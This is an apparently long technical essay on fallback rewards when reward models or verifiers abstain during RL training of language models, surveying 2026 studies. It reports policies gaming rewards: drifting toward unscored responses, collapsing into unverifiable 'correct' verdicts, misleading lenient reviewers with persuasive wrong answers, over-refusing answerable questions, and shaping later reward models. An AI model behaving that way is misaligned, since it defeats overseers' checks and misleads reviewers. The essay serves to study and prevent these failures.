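Suppose the reward model scores three responses in a group of four and abstains on the fourth. If the fourth gets a fallback reward of zero, training lowers its probability more than that of the lowest-scoring response. The fallback also affects the other three, because it counts toward the group's average. Training makes the response that scored 0.6 more likely if the fourth gets zero, but less likely if the fourth gets a reviewer's score of 1.

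Zero is an arbitrary choice for a reward model trained on comparisons. Subtracting 2 from every score for a prompt changes none of the model's preferences, so it could just as well have given the other responses −1, −1.4 and −1.8. A zero would then give the withheld response an advantage of 1.05, the highest in the group. A fixed value makes more sense on a scale whose numbers have a fixed meaning, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 5. It can also work when developers want fewer responses of some kind, as with the penalty for truncated answers.

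Leaving out the withheld response gives the other three the same advantages as assigning it the group mean. The results differ slightly if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Assigning the mean lowers the standard deviation, so the top response's advantage of 0.40 becomes 1.41, compared with 1.22 when the withheld response is left out. Both rules need at least two responses with different scores. If only one response has a score, that score is the mean, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

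### Leaving out responses that judges dispute

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used the group mean as the fallback in a method called RaRE. It has no learned reward model. Two LLM judges rate each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt, and the system measures how far apart they are:

disagreement = (higher rating − lower rating) / range of the scale

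With a threshold of 0.30, the system abstains on a response when the ratings differ by more than 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The response then gets the mean reward of the group's undisputed responses, so its advantage is zero.

One version of RaRE also weights the judges by confidence. It uses the probabilities each judge assigns to the possible ratings to calculate that judge's average rating and variance, then gives the judge a weight of 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge assigns all its probability to a 4 and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The first judge has a weight of 1. The second has an average of 3 and a variance of 1, so its weight is 0.5 and the combined rating is 3.67. The judges' averages differ by one point, which is under the threshold, so the response keeps its score.

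The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts, with eight responses per prompt, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health questions whose answers are graded against rubrics. The policy scored 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 after training with a single judge, depending on the judge. The table shows the results for two pairs of judges.

| Pair of judges | Every response keeps its score | Disputed responses get the group mean |
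|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |

Neither pair of judges beat the best single judge until the system began to abstain. With Gemini and DeepSeek, abstaining on about 5% of responses was enough to beat it. The top score of 0.364 held up fairly well when a model from another family regraded the same answers, and RaRE still ranked first.

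On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, RaRE used a threshold of 0.40 and abstained on about 24% of responses. This raised the average accuracy over five training runs from 37.2% to 41.2%. The best single judge reached 40.6%, but the difference is not statistically significant.

The HealthBench gains may also be partly due to chance. The paper reports repeated training runs for GPQA but not for HealthBench, where the scores rise and fall as the threshold changes. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 with no abstention, 0.273 when the system abstained on 2% of responses, 0.330 at 5% and 0.301 at 9%. There is no obvious reason for the score at 2% to be so much lower than at 0% and 5%, so chance differences between runs are probably about as large as the reported gain.

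Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of abstention by taking rewards from GPT-4o-mini alone and using DeepSeek's ratings only to identify disputed responses. The score rose from 0.339 to 0.342. Most of RaRE's lead over GPT-4o-mini alone therefore seems to come from how it combines the two judges' ratings.

Some of the discarded disagreements had a right answer. One prompt described a girl who refuses to give bone marrow to save her mother's life, and asked whether others may overrule her. The rubric required a clear no, but the response argued that overruling her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the disputed responses, so most disputes arose because it was more lenient. A response like this one should be penalized, but assigning it the group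 mean prevents that. Liu and colleagues warn that the rule may discard cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem. A reviewer with the rubric could settle many of these disputes quickly.

A reviewer's label that arrives after the update is harder to use. In the group of four, the label changes every advantage, so the algorithm would have to recompute them all. By then the policy has also changed. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy wrote it, but the correction becomes less reliable as the two probabilities diverge.

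The closest experiment on late labels used no human reviewers. Liu and colleagues stored the disputed responses and reused them 10, 20 or 50 steps later, with a new score based on how the policy's own probabilities had changed. With Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, the policies scored 0.284, 0.248 and 0.264, compared with 0.295 for a policy trained without those responses. Unlike a person's label, these scores added no new information, so the result is weak evidence about human review. Until someone tests late human labels directly, using them to retrain the reward model is the safer choice.

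### When the whole group goes unscored

The group mean can't supply a reward when every response to a prompt lacks a score. This happens in *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which trained policies on mathematics problems without an answer key. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and the system sends only the most common final answer to a verifier based on Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One language model translates the problem and answer into Lean, a second checks the translation, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove it. If any attempt succeeds, solutions with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

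If every attempt fails, the result is an abstention and not evidence that the answer is wrong, because the system may have failed to translate or prove a correct answer. The verifier confirmed 88% of correct answers on the training problems, but on AIME 2025, a difficult competition, the translation step worked for only two thirds of the problems.

One possible fallback is to trust the majority and give its solutions 1 anyway. If the majority's share of the group is v, the advantages after scaling are

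majority: √((1 − v)/v)

others: −√(v/(1 − v))

When four of the eight solutions agree, those four each get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. When seven agree, the advantages are 0.38 and −2.65, so training strongly discourages the one different answer even if it is correct. Once all eight agree, every advantage is zero, and the reward does not correct the policy if the answer is wrong. In the experiments, policies trained on majority votes quickly settled on a single answer to most problems.

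Giving every solution a reward of zero avoids this, but it also makes every advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing from that problem at that step. The problems skipped this way are likely to be the hard ones, because translation fails more often on them.

Chen and colleagues propose a third fallback, called ResZero, which turns the group's disagreement into a reward:

majority solution: −cα(1 − α)

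other solution: α(z − z̄) + cα²

Here α is the majority's share and c, set to 0.01, is the strength of the penalty on the majority. For each solution outside the majority, z is the fraction of the other non-majority solutions that give the same answer, and z̄ is the average z. The rewards always add up to zero.

Suppose four solutions give answer A, three give B and one gives C. Each B solution agrees with two of the other three solutions outside the majority, so its z is 2/3. For C, z is 0, and the average over these four solutions is 0.5. The rewards are −0.0025 for A, 0.086 for B and −0.248 for C, and scaling turns them into advantages of −0.02, 0.84 and −2.42. The penalty barely affects the majority. Most of the update promotes the second most common answer, which the verifier has not checked.

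In a lopsided group, by contrast, where seven solutions agree and one differs, only c separates their rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels c. Each majority solution gets −0.38 and the dissenter gets 2.65, exactly the reverse of what they would get under the majority reward. This keeps the policy's answers varied. With c at zero, the number of distinct answers per problem fell sharply during training, while every positive value tested kept it high. But if the seven solutions were right and the verifier failed to find a proof, the update pushes the policy away from a correct answer.

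The table gives the average accuracy on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code and general ability for three policies.

| Reward when the proof fails | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the majority answer | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 for a randomly chosen answer | 30.1% | 27.8% | 37.0% |
| 0 for every solution | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| ResZero | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
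| *No verifier, 1 for the majority answer* | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| *Answer key* | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

ResZero did best of the four fallbacks and about as well as training with an answer key. But its lead over giving every answer zero is only 0.7 to 1.9 points, which is weak evidence that the more elaborate fallback is better, because larger gaps appeared between two setups that should be identical. Rewarding the majority answer after a failed proof should be the same as having no verifier, since the majority gets 1 whether or not the proof succeeds, yet the two differ by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 7.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. Something other than the reward must have caused these gaps, such as chance differences between training runs. Giving every answer zero was a reasonable choice, and it cannot reinforce a wrong answer.

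ResZero also requires final answers that a program can compare. Eight essays or eight pieces of advice rarely share a final answer, so the method does not apply to most of what reward models score.

### Subtracting uncertainty instead of abstaining

Abstention is all or nothing. A response just below the uncertainty threshold keeps its full score, and one just above it gets the fallback. The graded alternative is to keep every score and lower it according to its uncertainty:

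adjusted reward = r − λu

where u is the uncertainty and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model's best guess for the fourth response in the group of four is 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. With λ at 0.5, its reward is 0.8 and its advantage is 0.15. With λ at 1, its reward is 0.4 and its advantage is −0.15. At 0.75 the reward is 0.6, the same as the group mean, and the advantage is zero. The choice of λ therefore decides whether training encourages the response, discourages it or ignores it.

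Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy this way with PURM, which measures uncertainty by how much a response's distribution of possible scores overlaps with those of other responses, in this case the policy's own earlier ones. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps and then fell. With PURM and λ at 10, it peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps. The best of the other methods, which used the lowest score from five reward models, reached 50.3%. In two published examples, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model refused harmless questions that the PURM policy answered. These win rates are all peaks, so they somewhat overstate each method's performance, but PURM's later peak suggests that the penalty delayed when the policy began exploiting errors in the scores.

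Sun and colleagues chose λ by experiment. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for it. They imagine an adversary who may replace the reward model's distribution of possible rewards with a less favourable one, but pays a cost of τ times the KL divergence between the two. They take τ to be the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, though they note that the two could differ. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

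effective reward = −τ × ln(average of e^(−r/τ))

If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this simplifies to μ − σ²/(2τ). With τ at 0.5, the fourth response gets a reward of 1.2 − 0.64 = 0.56, and its advantage is close to zero.

The formula includes several older rules as special cases. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −1. The effective reward approaches the mean, 1.4, as τ grows large, and the lowest score, −1, as τ approaches zero. In between, it is 0.43 at τ = 1 and −0.68 at τ = 0.2. The simplified version is unsafe here because the scores form two clusters. At τ = 0.2 it gives −2.2, lower than any of the ten models' scores.

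The paper is purely theoretical, and its formula depends on a good estimate of the variance. With five reward models, the typical error in that estimate is about 71%. Using the same mathematics, but averaging over the possible rewards with no adversary, Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, μ + σ²/(2τ), in which uncertainty raises the reward. The reason to be pessimistic is therefore that training pushes the policy toward overrated responses, since probability theory alone doesn't require pessimism.

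### Good responses that look uncertain

The main objection to pessimism is that a reward model is also uncertain about responses that are good but unusual. An original proof may differ from everything in the training data as much as a nonsensical one does, and a penalty lowers both scores. Sun and colleagues saw a problem of this kind when they raised λ from 10 to 50. The policy failed to explore and never settled on a stable strategy.

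Developers can tune the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* has separate settings for disagreement between models and disagreement between people, so developers can penalize one more heavily than the other. The method was tested in grid worlds and on simulated robots, with artificial annotators, so the results offer little guidance on settings for language models.

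Another reply is to shrink the update instead of lowering the score. In UARM, Pan and colleagues treat the width of a response's predicted rating interval as noise and multiply its advantage by

weight = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response)

The signal variance is the part of the spread in the group's scores that noise doesn't explain. A very uncertain response gets a weight near zero, so training neither rewards nor punishes it. The original proof loses its reward, but training no longer penalizes it for being unusual.

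UARM can still penalize a good answer, as the paper's own example shows. Among four responses to a request for a brief tip, a good short answer scores 8, and a padded, heavily formatted one scores 20, which raises the mean to 9. UARM shrinks the padded answer's advantage almost to zero but still uses 9 as the baseline, so the good answer's advantage remains negative. If the reward model abstained on the padded answer and that answer's score were left out of the mean, the baseline would be 5.3 and the good answer's advantage would be positive. Pan and colleagues report no policies trained with UARM and leave wider tests in RLHF to future work.

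A third approach limits how far the policy can move toward or away from an uncertain response. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, strengthen the KL penalty where the reward's variance σ² is higher. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/(bσ²)), up to a constant, where r is the reward and b sets the overall strength of the penalty. With b at 0.5, the probability of a response that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0, grows by a factor of 7.4 if its variance is 1 but only 1.6 if its variance is 4.

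This works as intended only if the scores have a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt would make low-variance responses far more likely than high-variance ones, and so bring back a penalty for uncertainty. Subtracting 10 would do the opposite. Developers using an ordinary reward model would have to centre its scores first.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their cautious method is no more likely than ordinary training to produce a policy worse than the starting one. In a simulation with three possible responses, the chance of this was 39% with ordinary training and 0.15% with their method. They also note that ordinary training may achieve higher reward when the reward estimates are accurate. When they trained 80 language-model policies with each method, the rewards varied less among those trained with the cautious method. This consistency matters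 most to a developer who will train and release only one policy.

None of these methods can show that an unusual response is good, because that takes new evidence. If mathematicians label a sample of original proofs and developers retrain the reward model on those labels, its epistemic uncertainty about such proofs falls, and so does the penalty. A penalty on aleatoric uncertainty would still discourage a poem that half of readers love and half dislike, however many readers the developers asked. Developers who don't want to train policies toward bland responses should therefore base the penalty only on epistemic uncertainty.

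## Whether training moves a policy toward responses that cause abstention

How often a reward model abstains depends partly on the policy, which writes the responses it judges. If training gives higher rewards to unscored responses than to scored ones, the policy writes more of them, the review queue grows, and the reward model guides a shrinking share of training. Giving unscored responses lower rewards shrinks the queue, but this is good only if the policy has moved toward responses that the reward model judges correctly as well as confidently.

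### The incentive in a simple model

Take one prompt, and let m be the probability that the policy writes a response on which the reward model abstains. Suppose each update multiplies every response's probability by e^(step size × advantage) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This exponentiated update, also called a natural-gradient update, is simpler than the updates real language models receive. It gives a short formula for the log-odds of m:

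rate of change of ln(m / (1 − m)) = average reward of unscored responses − average reward of scored responses

The baseline in the advantage lowers both averages equally, so it cancels. One unit of time is the number of updates whose step sizes add up to 1.

Suppose m starts at 0.1, unscored responses get a fallback reward of 0.5, and scored responses average 0.4 throughout. The log-odds of m start at about −2.2 and rise by 0.1 per unit of time, so m reaches one half after about 22 units. If the gap between the two rewards were 0.01 instead of 0.1, this would take ten times as long, but m would still approach 1 in this model. The policy's average reward rises the whole time, from 0.41 to 0.45 when half the responses go unscored, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

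A KL penalty can stop the drift. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that chooses between answering and declining, and the same algebra applies here. If the policy has a separate parameter for each prompt, the log-odds settle at their starting value plus the reward gap divided by τ, the strength of the penalty. The gap of 0.1 raises the log-odds by 1 when τ is 0.1, so m stops at about 23%, and by 5 when τ is 0.02, so m stops at about 94%.

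An ordinary policy gradient multiplies the rate of change by m(1 − m), so the drift is slower when unscored responses are rare or nearly universal. The same gap would take about 133 units to bring m from 10% to 50%. If 1% of responses go unscored, 92% of groups of eight contain none, so most updates don't compare scored with unscored responses.

### What each fallback encourages

The table shows the formula's results for a hard prompt, where scored responses average 0.4, and an easy one, where they average 0.8. In every case, 10% of responses go unscored at the start. The figures are the shares of responses that go unscored after 10 units of time, with no KL penalty.

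| Reward for unscored responses | Hard prompt | Easy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 23% | 0.6% |
| Fixed at 0 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Mean of the scored responses | 10% | 10% |
| Reviewers' ratings, averaging 0.1 above the scored responses | 23% | 23% |
| The same ratings minus a charge of 0.3 for the review | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A generous fixed value for unscored responses trains the policy to produce them on prompts where it does badly. This can be intended when the policy itself declines to answer. *TIAR* strengthens the effect by replacing the fixed reward for declining with one that depends on how often the policy's attempts succeed. With +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the reward for declining is 0.6 when 20% of attempts succeed and −0.6 when 80% do. When the reward model abstains instead, the effect is an unintended one, because the policy learns to get past hard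 prompts by writing something the reward model can't judge.

If abstentions receive a low reward, training moves the policy away from responses the reward model doesn't score and toward responses similar to its training data. This limits exploitation of the reward model on unfamiliar responses, but it also discourages original work. The policy can then earn more reward by writing better responses of a familiar kind or by adding features that the reward model confidently overrates.

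If a verifier abstains on a response and training assigns it the group's mean reward, the response has an advantage of zero, so training pushes the policy neither toward it nor away from it. The same is true of any constant fallback reward when the verifier abstains on every response in the group.

If human reviewers supply the missing rewards, training moves the policy toward responses that need review whenever those responses earn more on average than the ones the reward model scores. Sometimes the higher reward is deserved, but it can also come from lenient reviewing. Suppose the responses sent to review deserve 0.5 on average and the scored ones get 0.6. Accurate reviewers would leave a gap of 0.1 that moves the policy away from responses that need review. Reviewers who add 0.2 out of leniency would reverse the gap and move the policy toward them at the same rate. Developers can check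 for leniency by having the reviewers rate a sample of responses that the reward model also scored.

Penalizing the policy for each review would shorten the queue, but it would also push the policy toward responses that the reward model scores confidently, whether or not those scores are right. With a penalty of 0.2, a good response that a reviewer rates at 0.8 earns 0.6, less than a bad response that the reward model confidently scores at 0.7. The burden of review should therefore affect the threshold for abstaining, as in the deferral rule, and not the policy's reward.

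### Where the simple model breaks down

The model holds the average score fixed, but training is meant to raise it. Suppose the scored average starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.01 per unit of time, while the fallback stays at 0.5. The gap closes after 10 units, when m has reached only about 15%, and then reverses. If the average rises by 0.001 per unit instead, m reaches 94% before the gap closes. The slower case is probably worse than this calculation suggests, because a policy that produces few scored responses has little opportunity to learn from scores.

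The model also treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. An update on one prompt therefore changes the policy's responses to others, so m can change even with a neutral fallback. If long responses get higher scores and also make the reward model abstain more often, training on the scored responses makes the policy write longer responses. More of its responses then go unscored, even though each unscored response has an advantage of zero.

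Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, can change the direction of the drift. Che and colleagues show that when all but one of a group's responses get the same fixed reward, the size of the remaining response's advantage doesn't depend on how much its reward differs from theirs. In a group of eight, the advantage is 2.65 if its reward is higher and −2.65 if it is lower. Suppose the fallback reward is 0.5 and the one scored response gets 0.6 three times in five and 0 otherwise. Scored responses average 0.36, so the simple model predicts drift toward unscored ones. With the division, training favours scored responses, because their reward is above the fallback more often than below it.

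### Rewards that are hidden but still count

Reinforcement learning theory has a model of missing rewards that looks similar but sets a different goal. In a monitored Markov decision process, a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees its reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent sees what the coins are worth only if it pushes a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, because the coin's value counts toward the agent's total reward even when the agent can't see it.

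When a language model is trained with an abstaining reward model, its updates depend only on the number the algorithm receives, with no hidden reward behind it. If a brilliant response gets a fallback of zero, its quality has no effect on training. Hiding a reward in the corridor makes the best policy harder to learn without changing which policy is best, whereas the choice of fallback changes which policy scores highest in training.

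The two problems are more alike when the agent can never see some rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent choosing between a path to gold bars, a path to a snake and a path whose outcome is always hidden. An optimistic agent keeps returning to the hidden path because no observation ever corrects its high estimate, and a generous fallback has the same effect. An agent that assumes the worst, like one trained with a low fallback, avoids the path even if it leads to a treasure worth more than the gold.

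Kazemipour and colleagues prefer the pessimistic assumption but found that it can discourage an agent from trying actions whose rewards are hard, but not impossible, to observe. Their algorithm therefore runs a second process that makes the agent seek out every reward it can observe before it assumes the worst about the rest. The nearest equivalent in RLHF is to have people review a sample of each kind of withheld response before assigning that kind a low fallback.

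### Evidence from experiments

A direct test would freeze the reward model and its threshold, train policies with different fallbacks, and record the share of responses that cause abstention at every step. No such experiment seems to have been published. The RaRE experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which the system abstains when two LLM judges disagree, come close. Liu and colleagues report the average share of disputed responses over a whole run, but not whether it rose or fell. An appendix plots rewards and response lengths over training, but not the share of disputed responses.

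The share of responses withheld may depend on how training goes. In the science runs, a threshold of 0.40 withheld 24% of responses, while a looser threshold of 0.45 withheld 25%. A looser threshold can't withhold more of the same responses, so the policies in the two sets of runs must have written responses that divided the judges to different degrees. This difference could be chance, and it doesn't show whether training makes disputed responses more or less common. After training with a single judge, the medical policies wrote responses averaging between 3,016 and 4,742 characters, compared with 1,610 for the starting model. If longer responses make judges disagree more, the share withheld would rise even though RaRE's fallback is neutral.

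Researchers could settle this with little extra work by recording the disputed share during training. Each RaRE run judged 64 responses per step, so over ten steps a share of 24% would have a standard error of about two percentage points. That is small enough for researchers to detect a substantial drift within a single run.

#### Verifiers that cannot check one of the verdicts

The closest experiment uses a verifier instead of a learned reward model. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained policies to say whether a Python function was correct or buggy. A policy that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the function failed, and it received a reward r if the verifier confirmed the failure. Running tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the answer "correct" earned a fixed reward b on every function, including buggy ones. So b works like a fallback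 for verdicts that the verifier can't judge.

If the policy's counterexamples succeed with probability p, reporting a bug earns pr on average. The simple model predicts that the policy will keep looking for bugs if pr/b is above 1 and will call everything correct if it is below 1. The researchers tested this with two code models, logic problems built in the same way, and a policy that could decline to answer mathematics questions. Most runs with ratios well below 1 ended with the policy giving the unchecked verdict almost everywhere, and no run with a ratio above 1 did.

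When the ratio was just below 1, the rise in the scored average decided the outcome. In one set of logic problems with a ratio of 0.95, the policy began to give the unchecked verdict more often, but the success rate of its checkable answers also rose, from 77% to about 87%, and all four runs recovered. After 160 steps, the policies gave the honest, checkable verdict on 68–85% of the problems that called for it. In a control, the reward for this verdict had the same average at the start but was random, so it didn't depend on whether the supporting evidence was valid. Every control run below the threshold collapsed. A reviewer who approves a fixed share of withheld responses regardless of quality would resemble this control, because the policy would get no more reward for improving.

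Shared parameters also had a strong effect in the experiments. Learning to call correct functions correct made one code model call buggy functions correct too. With a ratio of 1.25, this model identified only 26% of buggy functions after ten steps. When trained on buggy functions alone, it identified 92%, but by step 30 it was also calling every correct function buggy. Very high rewards for checkable verdicts had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions, down from 80% and 74% before training. By analogy, a fallback far below the usual scores could push a policy to make confident, checkable claims in cases where those claims are wrong.

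Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving a large reward for checkable verdicts at first and reducing it once the policy has improved. On the harder logic problems, policies trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio where others had fallen to 4–15%. A developer who wants a moderate fallback could similarly start with a lower one and raise it after the scored average passes the target value.

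The models in these experiments were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the same verdict always went unchecked, so it was always predictable. A learned reward model's abstentions depend on subtler features of a response, which a policy would have to find by trial and error. The policy would therefore probably drift more slowly than in these experiments, but whether it drifts toward or away from responses that cause abstention should depend on the same comparison of rewards.

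#### Policies that stop giving answers

Three other results concern policies that decline or fail to answer. None involves a reward model that abstains, but they are evidence about how strongly training can move a policy toward one class of response.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. The trained model was right on 66% of the roughly 35 questions it did answer, so it had probably not lost much legal ability. It may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, but the cause may be simpler. Its responses grew until they filled the limit of 256 tokens (word fragments), which cut off any answer placed at the end. The researchers cannot separate the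 two explanations. Either way, the share of unanswered questions rose sharply although the reward did not take it into account, and the share of unscored responses can rise in the same way under a neutral fallback.

A small change in reward can also sharply change how often a policy abstains. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for declining. When declining earned −1, the policy answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further to 0 made little difference.

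The simple model explains the drop better than it explains what followed. When declining earns −0.9, it is worthwhile only if the chance of a correct answer is below 5%. At a 4% chance, declining is better by only 0.02. But these experiments used a KL penalty of strength 0.001, so once training settles, that gap would raise the log-odds of declining by 20, enough for the policy to decline almost every time. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more generally that when several actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in reward can switch the best policy from one to another. Adding a term that rewards randomness makes the change gradual, though the policy then chooses the best action less consistently.

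The simple model does not explain why larger rewards had so little further effect. Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0.5 should make declining worthwhile on questions with up to a 75% chance of success, rather than 25%. Yet in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered changed by less than five percentage points. Shared parameters may be part of the reason, because changing the decision on one question can also change decisions on others. The result suggests that developers of abstaining reward models may not be able to control the abstention rate precisely by adjusting the fallback.

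Che and colleagues found the most extreme outcome, in which a policy stopped answering even questions it could answer. Their training mixture contained enough hard questions that answering everything would lose points on average, while declining earned zero. They tracked 500 easier questions held out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability that a 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer one of them fell from nearly 100% to less than 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

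In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward updates from the hard questions and left everything else the same, including the KL penalty. The median probability of answering the easier questions stayed near 100%. The reward updates on hard questions had therefore made the policy more likely to decline easy ones too, through shared parameters.

The KL penalty did not prevent the collapse, although in the simple model it pulls the policy back toward its starting point. Once the policy almost always declines, the small factor m(1 − m) multiplies both the reward's push and the penalty's pull, so neither has much effect. A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 more before recovering. Both runs restricted the first word to a choice between answering and refusing, which makes switching to refusal easier than learning which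 responses confuse a reward model. Still, they show that developers shouldn't rely on the KL penalty alone to keep the abstention rate stable. Developers should track the rate separately for easy and hard prompts.

### Pressure on human reviewers

When people rate the responses that a reward model declines to score, training also favors whatever earns high ratings from those people. Suppose reviewers approve 70% of persuasive wrong answers and 60% of correct answers in plain language. If an approval is worth 1 and a rejection 0, the log-odds of writing the persuasive wrong answer over the plain correct one rise by 0.1 per unit of time. Reviewers are especially likely to be misled when the reward model abstains, because those cases are often hard for people too.

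Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that RLHF can make human evaluators err more often. According to Xu's summary, the models shifted from truthful responses to persuasive but misleading ones that exploited biases in human feedback. The newer results described above come from automated checks, but they suggest how human reviewers could fail. Sahoo and Shenk tested the citations their legal model produced after training, and every case name they extracted passed a check for plausible formatting. A reviewer who checked only a citation's format would probably accept it too, so Sahoo and Shenk recommend looking up each case in a database.

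In the logic problems, training changed what the policy reported more than what it could distinguish. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations. In ten policies that had collapsed into the unchecked verdict, the classifier still ranked the two kinds of problem correctly in 92–99% of pairs. A policy that gives a reviewer a misleading answer may therefore still have the information for a better one, and developers may get it by rewarding evidence that the reviewer can check.

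The pressure on reviewers grows with the share of rewards that come directly from them. If their labels arrive too late for the current update and are used only to retrain the reward model, the policy can benefit from their mistakes only in later rounds. Developers can measure the problem by regularly giving reviewers some of the policy's latest responses to questions with known answers. A rising approval rate for wrong answers would show that the policy is learning to exploit reviewers' mistakes.

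### How the policy affects later reward models

Retraining the reward model on withheld cases gives the policy's responses a second effect, because they help to determine future scores. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats the policy as a leader and the reward model as a follower that trains on what the leader writes. It measures a response's "self-influence", which is how much one step of training on the response would change the response's own score:

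self-influence = (gradient of the score) · (−gradient of the training loss)

Both gradients are with respect to the reward model's weights, and the dot is an inner product. If the loss is half the squared difference between label and score, the expression becomes (label − score) × the squared length of the score's gradient. Training the reward model on a response whose label is higher than its current score therefore raises that response's score, and raises it more if the score is sensitive to small changes in the weights.

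An abstaining reward model usually computes a score even when it doesn't report one, so the same formula applies. If lenient reviewers rate the responses on which the model abstained above their internal scores, retraining raises the scores of similar responses. Retraining also makes such responses more familiar to the reward model, so it abstains on them less often and confidently scores them too high. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy gets no reward in that round for influencing the next reward model. But its responses still enter the new training data, and any flaw they share with the reviewers' judgments can grow from round to round.

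*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether repeated retraining corrects a bias that RLHF amplifies. In each round, the researchers sampled four responses from the best policy so far to each of 2,560 new prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them. They added these rankings to the earlier data, trained a new reward model and then trained the original policy again. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and more slowly in the fourth. Retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth round, but the policy's win rate also improved less.

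A developer who stopped after two or three rounds would have concluded that new labels did not help. The experiment used rankings of responses to every new prompt, so a system that collects labels only when the reward model abstains might need more rounds.

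## Errors that abstention does not catch

A reward model can become much less accurate without abstaining more often. In the four-band example, the model accepts 700 of 1,000 comparisons and gets 46 of them wrong. Suppose ten of those errors involve apologetic responses, which the model always scores confidently and too high. Training then rewards the policy for apologising, until 100 of every 700 accepted comparisons are errors of this kind. If the other 600 keep their old error rate of 5.2%, they add about 31 errors, bringing the total to 131. Selective risk has risen from 6.6% to about 19%, while coverage is still 70%. A developer who watched only the abstention rate would see no change, and the average reward would have gone up.

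A small reward error can produce a shift of this size. Under the formula for the optimal policy, with τ at 0.5, an unearned bonus of 1.2 points multiplies the odds of a response by about 11.

### Why the calibration guarantee fails

When the developer calibrated the threshold, the upper bound on the error rate for these 700 comparisons was 8.3%. That bound applied to comparisons like those in the calibration set. Training the policy changed the distribution of comparisons, because the policy generates the responses that the reward model scores, and training favoured responses that the reward model overrates.

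Ackermann and colleagues show that collecting more comparisons before training would not solve this. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so even the best fit has errors somewhere. The best fit to the starting policy's responses can have large errors on responses that this policy rarely writes, because those errors barely affect its overall accuracy. Once training makes those responses common, a different fit would be better. Even with unlimited data from the starting policy, the reward model is typically the best available only for the first update.

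Wrong answers may also become harder to recognise as policies improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in verifiers and LLM judges. In one study, a verifier with no answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. That study compared fixed models, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens as a single policy improves during training.

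The review's main conclusion is that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger it. Suppose a verifier approves a random share f of wrong answers and rejects a random share m of correct ones. Then

expected reward = f + (1 − f − m) × correctness

where correctness is 1 or 0. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant f, so random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it, as long as f + m is below 1. In one experiment, a policy's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 5% to 72% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 76%.

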